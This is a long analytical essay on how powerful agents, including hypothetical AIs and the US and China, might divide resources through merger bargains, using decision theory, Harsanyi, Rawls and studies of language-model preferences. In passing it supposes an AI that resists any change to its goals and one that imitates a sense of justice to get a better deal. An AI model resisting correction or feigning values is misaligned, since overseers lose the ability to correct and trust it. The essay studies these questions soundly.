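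How hard this is depends again on attitudes to risk. Suppose a country that holds 5,000 units under the deal could try to seize all 10,000, but would be left with 1 if it failed. With logarithmic utility, it would hold back if the chance of failure were more than about 8%. If it valued every unit equally, it would hold back only if that chance were more than about 50%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses similar reasoning about agreements to limit AI development. An agreement is more stable if breaking it first adds little to a side's chance of winning, and if keeping it greatly reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides.

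Forethought considers several ways to enforce a deal. The two powers could grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations, as long as each can observe the other and no single violation is decisive. But one side might develop the key technology in secret. Each could instead install AI systems that would punish its own government for breaking the deal, though the other side would have to verify that the systems worked as described. The powers could also build a joint military force under AI control, or gradually combine functions until neither could manage alone.

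A merger is the most far-reaching agreement of this kind. In a reply to Forethought's summary of the paper, one reader proposes that the US and China build a joint superintelligence in which each has some influence, instead of dividing space between two camps. This would also make the deal easier to enforce, because neither country would keep a separate AI that it could use to break it. But both would have to give up their own projects while the race was still undecided, and the side pulling ahead would have the most reason to delay.

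### The remote-controlled cake maker

Some agents might keep their side of a bargain without enforcement. Oesterheld gives an example with two agents and a distant machine that makes only one flavor of cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and Agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one they have no cake and don't know the machine's flavor. On day two they learn the flavor, and each can press one of two buttons. The first sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. The agents can't communicate, but they reason alike, so each expects the other to reach the same conclusion about how to compromise.

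On day one their positions are symmetrical, so equal weights are an obvious choice. Under these weights, Agent 1 gets all the cake if it is strawberry and Agent 2 gets it all if it is vanilla. On day two they learn that the cake is vanilla. Agent 1 now gets nothing, which is worse for it than having no compromise.

If the agents chose the weights on day two, they might count Agent 1's utility twice as much as Agent 2's, to make up for Agent 1's weaker liking for vanilla. Oesterheld notes that variance normalization would give this result. Each agent would then send its cake to the other.

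To compare these plans, suppose that the flavors are equally likely, that an agent can send itself one unit of cake, and that a unit is worth 2 in the agent's favorite flavor and 1 in the other:

| What the agents do | Agent 1's utility if vanilla | Agent 2's utility if vanilla | Each agent's expected utility on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their own cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Choose new weights on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
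| Keep the equal weights from day one | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Both agents would sign a contract on day one to keep the equal weights, but by day two Agent 1 would want to get out of it.

### Why an updateless agent keeps the old weights

Updateless choice means following the policy one would have chosen before learning one's own situation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a policy as a map from observations to actions. An updateless agent chooses the best map and then takes the action that the map assigns to what it observes. Agent 1 still learns that the cake is vanilla, but it responds by sending the cake to Agent 2.

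Agent 1 can keep to the weights without having committed to them in advance. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes an agent that never made a commitment, realizes it would have liked to, and acts as if it had. Agent 1 can reason that if agents like itself dropped the weights whenever the flavor turned out to be unfavorable to them, Agent 2 would have done so in the strawberry case, and both would have had worse prospects on day one.

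An ordinary expected-utility agent will reply that there is no strawberry cake, since it knows the machine makes vanilla and it cares about what it can still get. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* answers that an agent choosing among policies can always imitate one that chooses after observing, but not the other way round. This shows that choosing a policy does at least as well when judged from the start, but not that an agent must judge from there. Agent 1 may therefore have good reason to want a contract on day one if it isn't sure that Agent 2 is updateless.

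### Fixing the weights before knowing the game

Oesterheld credits Stuart Armstrong with a similar game in an earlier post, *If you don't know the name of the game*. Two players bargain over a few euros, with outcomes such as €2 each, or €3 for one and €1 for the other. Another option gives one player an aircraft carrier and the other nothing.

If the players bargain after learning who has been offered the carrier, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that player a one-half chance of getting it and the other player a one-half chance of €3. Before they know, each player therefore has a one-quarter chance of the carrier and an expected 75 cents. They would do better to agree beforehand that whoever receives the offer takes the carrier, since each would then have a one-half chance of it.

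Armstrong generalizes this to any set of games that the players might face with known probabilities. They should fix one relative weight in advance and maximize the weighted sum in every game. No other plan can give both players more on average, because it would then have a higher average weighted sum, and this plan already achieves the highest possible sum in each game. Conversely, any plan that is Pareto optimal before the players know the game must maximize a sum with the same weight in every game, although ties may need a separate rule.

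The same argument covers a series of independent games. It fails if the players compete for a left shoe in one game and the matching right shoe in the next, because winning the left shoe makes the right one more valuable. The players must also agree on the probabilities. If they don't, they need Critch's shifting weights, which *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* treats as a kind of side payment.

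Armstrong admits that the players still have to bargain over the weight, and each will want its own utility to count for more. His proof supports settling the weight early but doesn't show that equal weights are better than any others.

A commenter on the post asks why the players should stick to the weight instead of making a new bargain when new information arrives. Once they know the game, one of them may have no reason to cooperate except a commitment from its "younger and more ignorant days."

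### Dworkin's objection

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a stronger objection against Rawls, whose parties never made any commitment. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all," rather than a pale form of an actual one.

Suppose that on Monday I don't know what my painting is worth and would sell it to you for $100, but luckily for me you don't ask. On Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. A court can't make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have accepted that price on Monday.

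Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest from their actual interest. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in my antecedent interest even if it loses. Antecedent interests depend on what I know at the time. Before a race, it may be in my interest to sell you my ticket on a long shot for twice what I paid. It would still be unfair for you to take the ticket at that price once the horse is about to win.

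Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent matters in some cases. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether he would agree to a transfusion. But the doctor is asking what the man wants in his present circumstances, whereas Rawls uses the original position to ask what people would have wanted in circumstances they were never in.

Dworkin's objection applies to merger weights that a third party derives from a veil of ignorance without P and Q's agreement, but not to an agreement that the US and China actually sign while the odds are uncertain. If I had sold the painting on Monday, the sale would stand. Dworkin accepts that a real agreement is in itself a reason to comply, even for someone who misjudged their own interests.

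Rawls's defenders can answer that he never meant the contract to bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the original position as a hypothetical perspective that we can adopt when reasoning about justice. This is a good answer for people who want to know what is fair, but it gives an agent that cares only about its own goals no reason to adopt that perspective.

Updateless choice can give such an agent a reason only under certain conditions. Suppose that on Monday the painting was equally likely to be worth $180 or nothing, and it turns out to be worth $180. An updateless seller would hand it over for $100 if the buyer would also have paid $100 for a worthless painting. As judged on Monday, selling in either case is worth $100, while keeping the painting is worth $90 on average. If the buyer would have backed out when the painting was worthless, agreeing to sell is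 worth only $50 on average, so the seller keeps it.

An updateless agent therefore has a reason to keep a bargain it never made if the other party would have kept its side too. This answers Dworkin only for agents that choose by policy and can predict each other reliably. Dworkin asked what it is fair to enforce, and this reason doesn't justify forcing the bargain on an agent that chooses differently.

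Updateless choice also does not turn P into Harsanyi's observer. P can ask which policy it would have chosen before it knew whether it would be strong or weak, but it still judges every policy by its own goals. Sharing with Q when P is strong serves those goals only if Q would share when Q is strong. Because P never has to value an outcome by Q's goals, this reasoning can support sharing without supporting equal weights.

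### How far back should the ignorance reach?

The best policy in advance depends on how far in advance we evaluate it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) notes that one way of calculating a policy's value depends on the exact moment we choose. We could even choose a moment before the agent's birth and imagine that it could choose its own genes.

In Forethought's example, the US has a 90% chance of winning today, had an even chance last year and had a 20% chance five years ago. The Nash solution gives the US about 8,850 units using today's odds, 5,000 using last year's and 2,150 using the odds from five years ago. The US would prefer to use today's odds and China would prefer those from five years ago, and being updateless doesn't determine which date they should use.

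The need for reciprocity limits how far back the parties can go. Going further back is useful to the US only if China, had it come out ahead, would have gone back as far. A natural choice is the last moment when both parties existed with their present goals, neither knew who would win, and they could have made a deal. There may be no such moment if one party is an AI that a dominant company built last week.

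Oesterheld thinks information that would shift the weights could be harmful, and suggests persuading potential cooperators to become updateless before they encounter it. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says updateless agents don't need to stay ignorant, because they respond to new information in the way their past selves would have wanted. The post's author agrees but replies that these agents' policies still depend on their starting beliefs, so agents who start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

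The US and China could clash in this way. If the US reasons from even odds, it will expect 5,000 units, while China will expect 7,850 if it reasons from the time when it had an 80% chance of winning. Together, these claims exceed the total available. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* warns that AIs able to make credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands like these. The parties therefore also have to agree on a shared starting point, which may take as much bargaining as the weights.

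### Committing too early

The earlier the parties make an agreement, the less they know about what they are agreeing to. Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people may make them before they are wise enough. Every insurance contract leaves someone worse off in hindsight, and the parties accept this when they sign. That is different from realizing later that they reasoned badly even given what they knew, for example by selling their claim to future resources because they couldn't imagine wanting so much.

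Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little money. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

Limiting how much each party can commit, say to 10% of its eventual resources, would reduce the harm from mistakes. The parties could also agree for a fixed period and then renegotiate, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed its signatories to do after 30 years. But a side that had become stronger would demand better terms, and both might race to improve their positions before the deadline.

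Another safeguard is a clause that cancels the deal if a future AI judges that the parties misunderstood it when they signed. The AI would have to determine whether a party had misunderstood the deal or had only been unlucky, and whoever won the race would have a strong incentive to claim that the deal had been a mistake.

In another reply to Forethought's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser successors to interpret them fairly. Parties to a merger could partly follow this by agreeing now that winning the race won't increase a party's weight, since the winner would refuse such a term later. They could leave open how to measure each party's utility until they understand their goals better.

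## Whether Harsanyi's observer can imagine being a non-human agent

Parties can put off deciding how to measure their utilities, but they will eventually have to compare them. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons because, once we allow for differences in taste, upbringing and circumstances, other people's basic psychological reactions are much the same as our own. In 1977 he named this assumption the similarity postulate. Two AIs, or an AI and a human government, may have no such similarity to rely on.

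### What the similarity postulate does

The similarity postulate underlies Harsanyi's universal utility function. Broome showed that we can't use this function to decide which person to prefer being, but it does give the observer a starting point. The observer knows from experience how well a position satisfies someone like themselves, and can try to work out how well it would satisfy someone with a different history.

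Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, admitted that we know the function only roughly and make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures, but he argued that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. His hardest case was a group of people who claim to greatly enjoy an obscure kind of abstract art that he cannot enjoy despite his best efforts. There may be no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. This didn't worry him much because few important decisions depend on such cases, but a merger with a paperclip maximizer would depend entirely on one.

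In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi described two ways to compare people's satisfaction. We could infer it from psychological laws, but he thought we knew far too little about them. He therefore recommended empathy, which means imagining ourselves in someone's position with that person's attitudes. We can't fully escape our own biases, but he thought we could come close, just as a historian with strong political views can still write fairly about the past.

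Harsanyi also explained that empathy works because people share a human nature and biological needs, and therefore most of their basic desires. He wrote that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures that didn't want company. This explains why such creatures and humans want different things, but not how to compare what the creatures gain from solitude with what humans gain from friendship.

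Without a shared psychology, the observer can't use its own case as a guide. Someone could still write a function that takes any agent's design and any outcome and returns a number, but they would first have to choose a unit for each kind of agent, which is what the function was supposed to determine.

### Can source code replace empathy?

AIs may be easier to inspect than people. P and Q could exchange source code, or find the parts of their neural networks that encode their goals. This would help them catch lies, such as P's claim that it has no use for fewer than 99 units, but it would not give them a common unit of utility.

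Suppose P's code includes a line that multiplies all its utilities by 10 before it compares its options. P would make the same choices without that line. But if the observer used the utilities in the code without rescaling them, P would have ten times Q's weight, and Q's share would fall from 25 units to a quarter of a unit.

Neural networks have the same problem. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained simple formulas to predict a language model's utilities from its internal activity, and the formulas worked better for larger models. But they had first calculated those utilities from the model's choices, on an arbitrary scale, and the formulas reproduced that scale.

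Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a more direct measure. They asked models to choose between investments and recorded the logits, the internal scores that determine how likely a model is to give each answer. An extra percentage point of expected return raised an investment's score by 1.48 in Gemma 4 (31B) and by only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 (8B). A larger increase means that the model chooses less randomly, so it would be strange to conclude that Gemma's preference for returns is 38 times as strong. They also trained a model to have a particular attitude to risk, using a formula that sets the size of the scores separately. A developer could therefore enlarge an agent's scores before a merger without changing its preferences.

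AIs with similar origins might have more in common. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data. But their measure of similarity stays the same if we double one model's utilities, so it can't show whether one model's preferences are stronger than the other's. Agents whose goals have converged also have little to bargain over, so P and Q most need a comparison when they are least alike.

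The parties also can't simply ask a language model to take the observer's place. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models quantify a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, for example by estimating what the person would pay. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. The models' judgments about an unfamiliar AI would probably be worse, since their training data is full of human preferences.

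Broome offers a way to compare utilities without empathy. According to Nebel's comment on Harsanyi's theorem, Broome thinks that when we judge whether one person's benefit counts for more than another's, we are already comparing the two benefits. If P and Q agree that full control by P would count for as much as full control by Q, they have made the comparison without either imagining being the other. This works for any agents that can agree on such a judgment. But they can't use the comparison to justify the weights, because they made it by deciding how much each gain counts.

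### What it adds to be the paperclip maximizer

Being a particular human seems to involve having that person's health, friendships and daily experiences as well as their preferences. A paperclip maximizer cares only about how many paperclips exist, including those made after it is gone, so it would accept its own destruction to get one more.

A merger might well destroy P, since the parties hand over everything to the successor and could then shut down. P's goals would still give the observer a reason to care what the successor does, because they concern paperclips. If the observer cared only about what happened to P itself, nothing the successor did after P shut down would matter.

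The observer already knows P's ranking, so the only useful thing it could learn by imagining being P is the weight *a*, which sets how much P's gains count compared with Q's. But if P has no experiences, there is nothing to imagine. An equal chance of being P or Q then only means that the two rankings count equally, and the unit for comparing P's gains with Q's has to come from some other method.

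Some defenders of the observer would accept this. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe Harsanyi's idea as deriving moral principles from what someone would choose without morally irrelevant information. On this view, the observer is only a device for impartiality. An employer can remove the names from job applications without knowing what it is like to be any of the applicants, and an observer can ignore which party is which in the same way.

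This reply defends equal treatment, but it gives Q no way to compare P's gains with its own. The device works as well for AIs as for people, but it leaves the value of a open. The parties must therefore add a normalization and defend it as fair, a step that empathy was supposed to make unnecessary among humans.

### Goals or welfare

If each ranking gets a vote, the parties must decide whose rankings count. For Harsanyi, a person's utility is how well their life satisfies their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts. He thought that more than experience matters, because people want real success and love, not a convincing illusion of them. A paperclip maximizer wants real paperclips, so it can have utility in this sense without feeling anything.

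The observer also can't dismiss paperclips as pointless, because Harsanyi thought outsiders couldn't call someone's choice of career wrong by standards the person didn't share. He did exclude compulsions, such as a neurotic's constant hand washing, but only because they conflict with what the person wants at a deeper level. A paperclip maximizer may have no deeper wish to stop making paperclips.

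Many utilitarians count welfare instead, meaning how well a life goes for the one living it. On most such views, an agent that can't feel anything has no welfare. The mathematics doesn't favor either side because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, expected utility theory can describe how good outcomes are for someone as well as what that person prefers.

The difference is easy to see in a case that the writer Brian Tomasik has used, in which 99.99% of all agents want paperclips. Suppose there are 9,999 paperclip maximizers without feelings, each with P's utility function, and one sentient agent, Q. On the original scales, the observer's choice depends on what it counts:

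| What gets equal weight | Total weight on paperclips | Units for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's goals | 0.9999 | 0.00000025 |
| Each distinct goal | 0.5 | 25 |
| Each sentient agent's welfare | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the paperclip maximizers are sealed in a box and can neither help nor harm anyone. Q no longer has any reason to bargain with them, but an observer who counts each agent's goals would still give them almost everything. People who find this absurd may have been willing to make paperclips only out of prudence. To reject it, they have to argue that goals without feelings don't matter in themselves. They can't object that the boxed agents are powerless, because the observer is supposed to ignore power.

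Counting welfare protects Q only if the observer is almost certain that the others feel nothing. If each of them has a 10% chance of being sentient, and paperclips improve the lives of those that are, they count in expectation as about 1,000 sentient agents, and Q gets 0.000025 units. Q's share returns to 25 units only if the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

P and Q would probably choose to count goals, since each wants its goals served and P would reject a merger that ignored its own. Someone judging the merger from outside could still count welfare.

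### How coherent are AI preferences?

We defined P and Q as expected-utility agents. The evidence on whether real AI systems are expected-utility agents is mixed, and most of it comes from language models.

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

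Combining answers can make a model look more consistent than it is. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and tested each of 60 sets of choices separately. In 60% of the sets, a single ranking fit the model's choices, meaning that the model gave every choice the ranking required a probability of at least 50%. Only 13% of the sets fit a single ranking when the researchers raised that threshold to 90%. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons.

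When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers. Some of the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found may have a similar cause. But Wasson and colleagues paired violations of similar severity, so many choices may have been close. Close choices are the easiest to reverse.

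Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that one model may contain several rankings. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven models and four tasks, a single ranking with random errors couldn't explain the inconsistencies, even after the researchers controlled for wording and order. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. For the car dilemmas, it took nearly five rankings to account for one model's choices, but only one for Gemma 4 (31B). The test doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, because it assumes that errors are equally large for every option, while their model lets some outcomes be noisier than others. If Chawla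 and colleagues are right, the observer would have to set weights for the rankings within a party before setting weights between parties.

An equal-weight sum requires stable preference strengths as well as a stable ranking. Buchanan and Foster found that 12 models ranked investments consistently, with transitivity scores between 0.86 and 1. But adding a clearly worse third investment often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no change.

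Buchanan and Foster measured models' answers before the models could reason, as did Wasson and colleagues. Longer reasoning might change the results. Other tests may not measure a model's own preferences.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for instance, the researchers told the models to maximize money before testing how they handled gambles, so a model could pass the test by following that instruction well.

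A model may also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated the preferences of seven models and could then predict 94% of their other choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because when urged to try hard, they produced the version judges preferred 76.8% of the time. They also did worse work when the promised outcome was harmful, so they hadn't simply ignored the promises.

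These results don't show that a more powerful AI would be incoherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increased with scale, and an AI able to bargain over the world's resources might be much more consistent than these models. But the parties can't assume that a ranking estimated from answers to questions describes a goal the successor should pursue.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent may also have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would prefer whichever option was slightly improved, but an agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference after the improvement.

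Suppose Q's preferences correspond to two utility functions, √x and 2x − x², where x is Q's share of the resources. Q prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under both functions. A coin toss for all 100 units has an expected utility of 0.5 under both. Getting 27 units for certain has a utility of 0.52 under the first function and 0.47 under the second, so Q prefers neither option. Q still prefers neither if the certain amount rises to 28 units.

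With equal weights, the first function would give Q 25 units and the second would give it 50. The observer can rule out giving Q less than 25 or more than 50, but it can't rank any two divisions in between, because the two functions always put them in opposite orders. The equal-weight sum therefore selects a range of divisions instead of one.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should keep such gaps in their objectives instead of forcing a complete ranking. A system that reaches a gap could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or search for a better option. A successor that did nothing would waste the resources, so P and Q would need to agree on a rule beforehand. If the rule took the middle of the range, Q would get 37.5 units, and an agent with complete preferences might pretend to be undecided.

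Incomplete preferences are hard to tell apart from inconsistent ones. A model that must choose between options it can't compare might pick whichever comes first, and this would look like the order effects that Wasson and colleagues found. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) discusses a similar ambiguity in the Allais pattern, a pair of choices between gambles that seems to violate the independence axiom. The philosopher Isaac Levi attributed these choices to incomplete preferences that don't violate independence.

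### Unbounded preferences

Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a setting in which Harsanyi's observer considers a finite list of outcomes, so every utility function has a highest and a lowest value. But the utility function of an agent that always prefers more paperclips may have no highest value, because the number of possible paperclips may have no upper limit.

Suppose the successor could spend all 100 units on a project with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a billion units for P. Success would give P a utility of 10 million, so the project's expected utility for P is 10. The best ordinary division gives P and Q a total utility of only 1.25. With equal weights, the successor would choose the project and almost certainly leave both parties with nothing.

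Some gambles have infinite expected value for P. If there is a one-half chance of 2 paperclips, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8 and so on forever, each possibility adds 1 to the expected number, so the total is infinite. If two plans both include this gamble, the equal-weight sum is infinite for both, and the observer can't prefer the one that is better for Q. Range normalization doesn't help, because P's utility has no maximum to set at 1. The problem remains if the successor gives any probability to there being no limit on the matter within reach, even if the amount is in fact finite.

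The parties could avoid these problems by writing complete, bounded utility functions for the successor to use in place of their actual preferences. But P would then have a reason to choose its upper limit strategically. If it claimed to have no use for more than 80 units, range normalization would make each of those units count for 1.25 times as much, and P would get 80 units instead of 75.

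## Whether Rawls's parties can include non-human agents

Rawls's parties divide primary goods instead of satisfaction, so they don't need anyone's utility function and can ignore the problems of incomplete and unbounded preferences. They also don't have to be individual humans, since Rawls's list of possible variations on the original position includes one in which the parties are states, churches or other corporate bodies.

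But his argument relies on facts about human motives, human needs and the rough equality of human strength. He remarks that the idea of autonomy suited to "superior or inferior natures" is probably different from ours. P and Q might differ from humans in all these respects.

### Who has a claim to justice

In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that moral persons have a right to equal justice. A moral person has two capacities, or will normally develop them. One is the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning a rational plan of life. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to apply and act on principles of justice. Anyone who has these capacities to a minimum degree has the same basic rights whatever their abilities, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it.

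Rawls treats these capacities as enough for equal justice but leaves open whether a being must have them. *Animals* (2015), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, limits equal justice to beings with both. In practice the two positions are close, because Rawls also doubts that we owe strict justice to creatures without a sense of justice. He thinks we owe animals compassion instead.

Suppose P wants only paperclips. It has a plan, but it would resist any change to its goal because, with a different goal, it would make fewer paperclips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moral persons as able to revise their conceptions of the good. Rawls's parties put liberty first partly to protect their freedom to make such revisions, but P has no use for that freedom.

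The sense of justice is a harder requirement for P to meet. Suppose P keeps agreements only when breaking them would leave it with fewer paperclips. Rawls discusses a similar case, the egoist, who cares only about his own wealth, pleasures and prestige. An egoist may do what a just person would do, but not for the just person's reasons. P isn't selfish, since it would accept its own destruction for one more paperclip, but it too treats justice only as a means. Rawls says a just person is not prepared to do certain things, whereas P would do anything that produced enough paperclips.

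An updateless P comes closer, because it would keep some bargains even when it could gain by breaking them. But it would still have no reason to be fair to an agent that could never have helped or harmed it.

Fair rules could still apply to P. Rawls considers people whose aims give them no good reason to maintain a sense of justice, and says that others may require them to comply, with penalties if necessary, though "their nature is their misfortune." In a merger, the successor could enforce the terms on parties that didn't care about justice. But this doesn't explain why anyone would owe P an equal share. For people, Rawls says that we owe justice to those who can give it in return.

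An agent that can rewrite its own motives might give itself the sense of justice it lacks. Rawls assumes that people can change their desires only gradually. But if Q refused to merge with any agent that lacked a sense of justice, P might give itself one to get the deal. Afterward, P would refuse to cheat even when cheating would produce more paperclips. It would then seem to meet Rawls's condition, even though it had changed for the sake of paperclips.

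The origin of the motive can still matter. Rawls says that a sense of justice in a just society is not "a compulsive psychological mechanism cleverly installed by those in authority" to make people follow rules that serve the authorities' interests. If a developer trained an AI to accept whatever share the developer offered, the AI's agreement would not be evidence that the share was fair.

### Animals behind the veil

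Some writers who apply Rawls to AI focus on justice for people. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI increasingly shapes the basic structure of society, so it must support citizens' rights and meet a standard of public justification. Bay (2023), in *Participation, prediction, and publicity*, rejects a proposal to let an AI work out a Rawlsian social contract for humans. Neither writer treats the AI as a party with its own claim to a share. A closer precedent for P and Q is the debate about whether the parties behind the veil might turn out to be animals.

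The philosopher Tom Regan argued that if the parties don't know their characters, aims or social positions, there is no good reason to tell them their species. Parties who might turn out to be cows would choose rules that protect cows. Donald VanDeVeer made a similar proposal in 1979. Mark Rowlands later argued that nobody deserves to be born rational any more than to be born rich, so by Rawls's own reasoning the veil should hide both.

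In *Contractualism and Animals*, Peter Carruthers rejects Regan's proposal. He sees morality as the rules that rational agents would accept for dealing with one another. This view is meant to explain where moral ideas come from and why we care about them, and he thinks the explanation fails if the rules must give equal standing to creatures that can't take part. He also objects to letting some of the parties represent animals, as a lawyer might represent a dog in a dispute over a will. If animals can have representatives, he sees no reason why plants, mountains and ancient buildings can't. Choosing only animals would require a prior belief that they have moral standing, which would make the argument circular.

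Carruthers's test is rational agency, not membership of a species, so his argument excludes cows but not necessarily P. P can understand rules and negotiate over them. However, it may not share the aim of reaching free and unforced agreement, which his account also attributes to the agents. Carruthers thinks humans evolved an innate desire to justify their actions to others, but an AI would have one only if its training or design produced it.

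Arvan (2016), in *Rightness as Fairness*, uses sentience as the test instead. In his version of the original position, you assume your interests could turn out to be those of any sentient being, human or not. Animals can't keep an agreement, so you keep it on their behalf. A cow therefore counts, but a paperclip maximizer that feels nothing doesn't, which reverses the results of Carruthers's test.

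Arvan answers the charge of circularity by arguing that people sometimes don't know what they will come to care about and don't want to bet on the most likely possibility. This gives them a reason to choose principles that all their possible future selves could accept, including selves that care about animals. But the argument gives P no reason to consider anyone else's interests, because P knows that it will always want paperclips.

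Some animals might have the sense of justice that Rawls requires. *Rawls and Animal Moral Personality* (2023) argues that social play and aversion to unequal treatment suggest that some animals have one within their own groups. Similar behavior would be weaker evidence in an AI, because the AI could have learned it from human examples or could be imitating it to get a better deal.

Even if everyone agreed on whom to include, the parties would find the choice hard to imagine. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), a section of Brian Barry's book *Theories of Justice*, considers someone choosing rules who might turn out to be either a human or another animal. Barry thinks this choice is hard to imagine because weighing human and non-human interests on the same scale is itself difficult. Rawls avoids such weighing by comparing primary goods, but this works only if the parties have needs in common.

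### What non-human parties would divide

In the first edition of his book, Rawls described primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want. In the preface to the revised edition, he instead described them as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life.

The first description fits artificial agents well. Energy, matter, computing power and freedom from interference would help them achieve almost any goal, a pattern that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. The second description fits badly because P isn't a citizen and may lack the moral capacities that citizens need these goods to develop.

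If P and Q use the first description, they still need an index, which combines the different goods into one number. Rawls would ask which combination the worst-off group would rationally prefer. He can expect a usable answer because he assumes that everyone's physical needs and psychological capacities are within the normal range, but artificial agents have no normal range.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 units of metal and 100 of energy, and that P can use only metal and Q only energy. The difference principle requires P and Q to have equal totals on the index, because one can gain only if the other loses. Each party first gets what it can use, up to its share of the index, and a resource that the index ignores goes to whichever party can use it:

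| What the index counts | Metal for P | Energy for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Metal and energy equally | 100 | 100 |
| Only metal | 50 | 100 |
| Only energy | 100 | 50 |
| A unit of energy as three units of metal | 100 | 66.7 |

If only metal counts, Q must receive 50 units of metal it can't use, because otherwise it would count as having nothing. If energy counts three times as much as metal, Q counts as richer than P, so P gets 33.3 units of energy it can't use. Trade can't correct either result, because the party that needs more has nothing the other wants.

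Asking the worst-off party doesn't help, because who is worst off depends on whose standard is used. Suppose P has all the metal and values only metal, while Q has all the energy and values only energy. Each is then worst off by the other's standard.

P and Q could avoid the index by taking half of each resource and trading. P would exchange its 50 units of energy for Q's 50 units of metal, and each would have everything it can use. This is a good argument for extending Rawls's approach to artificial agents, since they wouldn't have to compare their utilities. But they would need an index again to decide whether an unequal arrangement that could increase the total would help the worse-off party.

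Dividing resources also suits some kinds of goals better than others. Suppose agent N wants every planet left untouched, while agent P wants to turn planets into paperclips. If each controls half the planets, P achieves half of what it wants and N fails completely. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain that Rawls doesn't want institutions to measure people's success by any particular conception of a good life. Dividing the planets equally avoids such a measure, but it favors goals that an agent can pursue within its own share.

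Rawls accepts a similar result among people. If a majority hates a minority's religious practices, he gives no weight to the majority's wish to stop them when it conflicts with equal liberty. The majority still benefits from that liberty, because its members have their own lives and beliefs to protect. N, however, cares only about what happens to all the planets, so freedom to manage its own half has no value to it. A party behind the veil that might turn out to be N would have a reason to reject equal shares.

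### The strains of commitment

Rawls's parties also prefer his principles because they must be able to keep their agreement whatever position they turn out to have. A person can gamble while planning to escape a bad result, but can't honestly promise to accept a result they expect to find unbearable. Rawls calls this the strains of commitment. A society that maximizes average utility might require its least fortunate members to accept worse life prospects so that others can have more, and he thinks human beings may be unable to keep a promise to accept that.

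An artificial agent might have no difficulty keeping the agreement. After a merger, the loser may be unable to break it, and an agent that can rewrite its motives could remove any wish to do so. Rawls also argues that a society devoted to average utility would be unstable unless its citizens identified strongly with one another's interests, but designers might be able to build agents that do.

Rawls lets general facts about psychology affect which principles the parties choose, so his method could give a different result for agents that can reliably bind themselves. Such agents could promise to accept Harsanyi's average even if it left one of them with nothing. Rawls could still object to assuming equal chances and to averaging over different agents' aims, but he could no longer argue that the parties might be unable to keep their promise.

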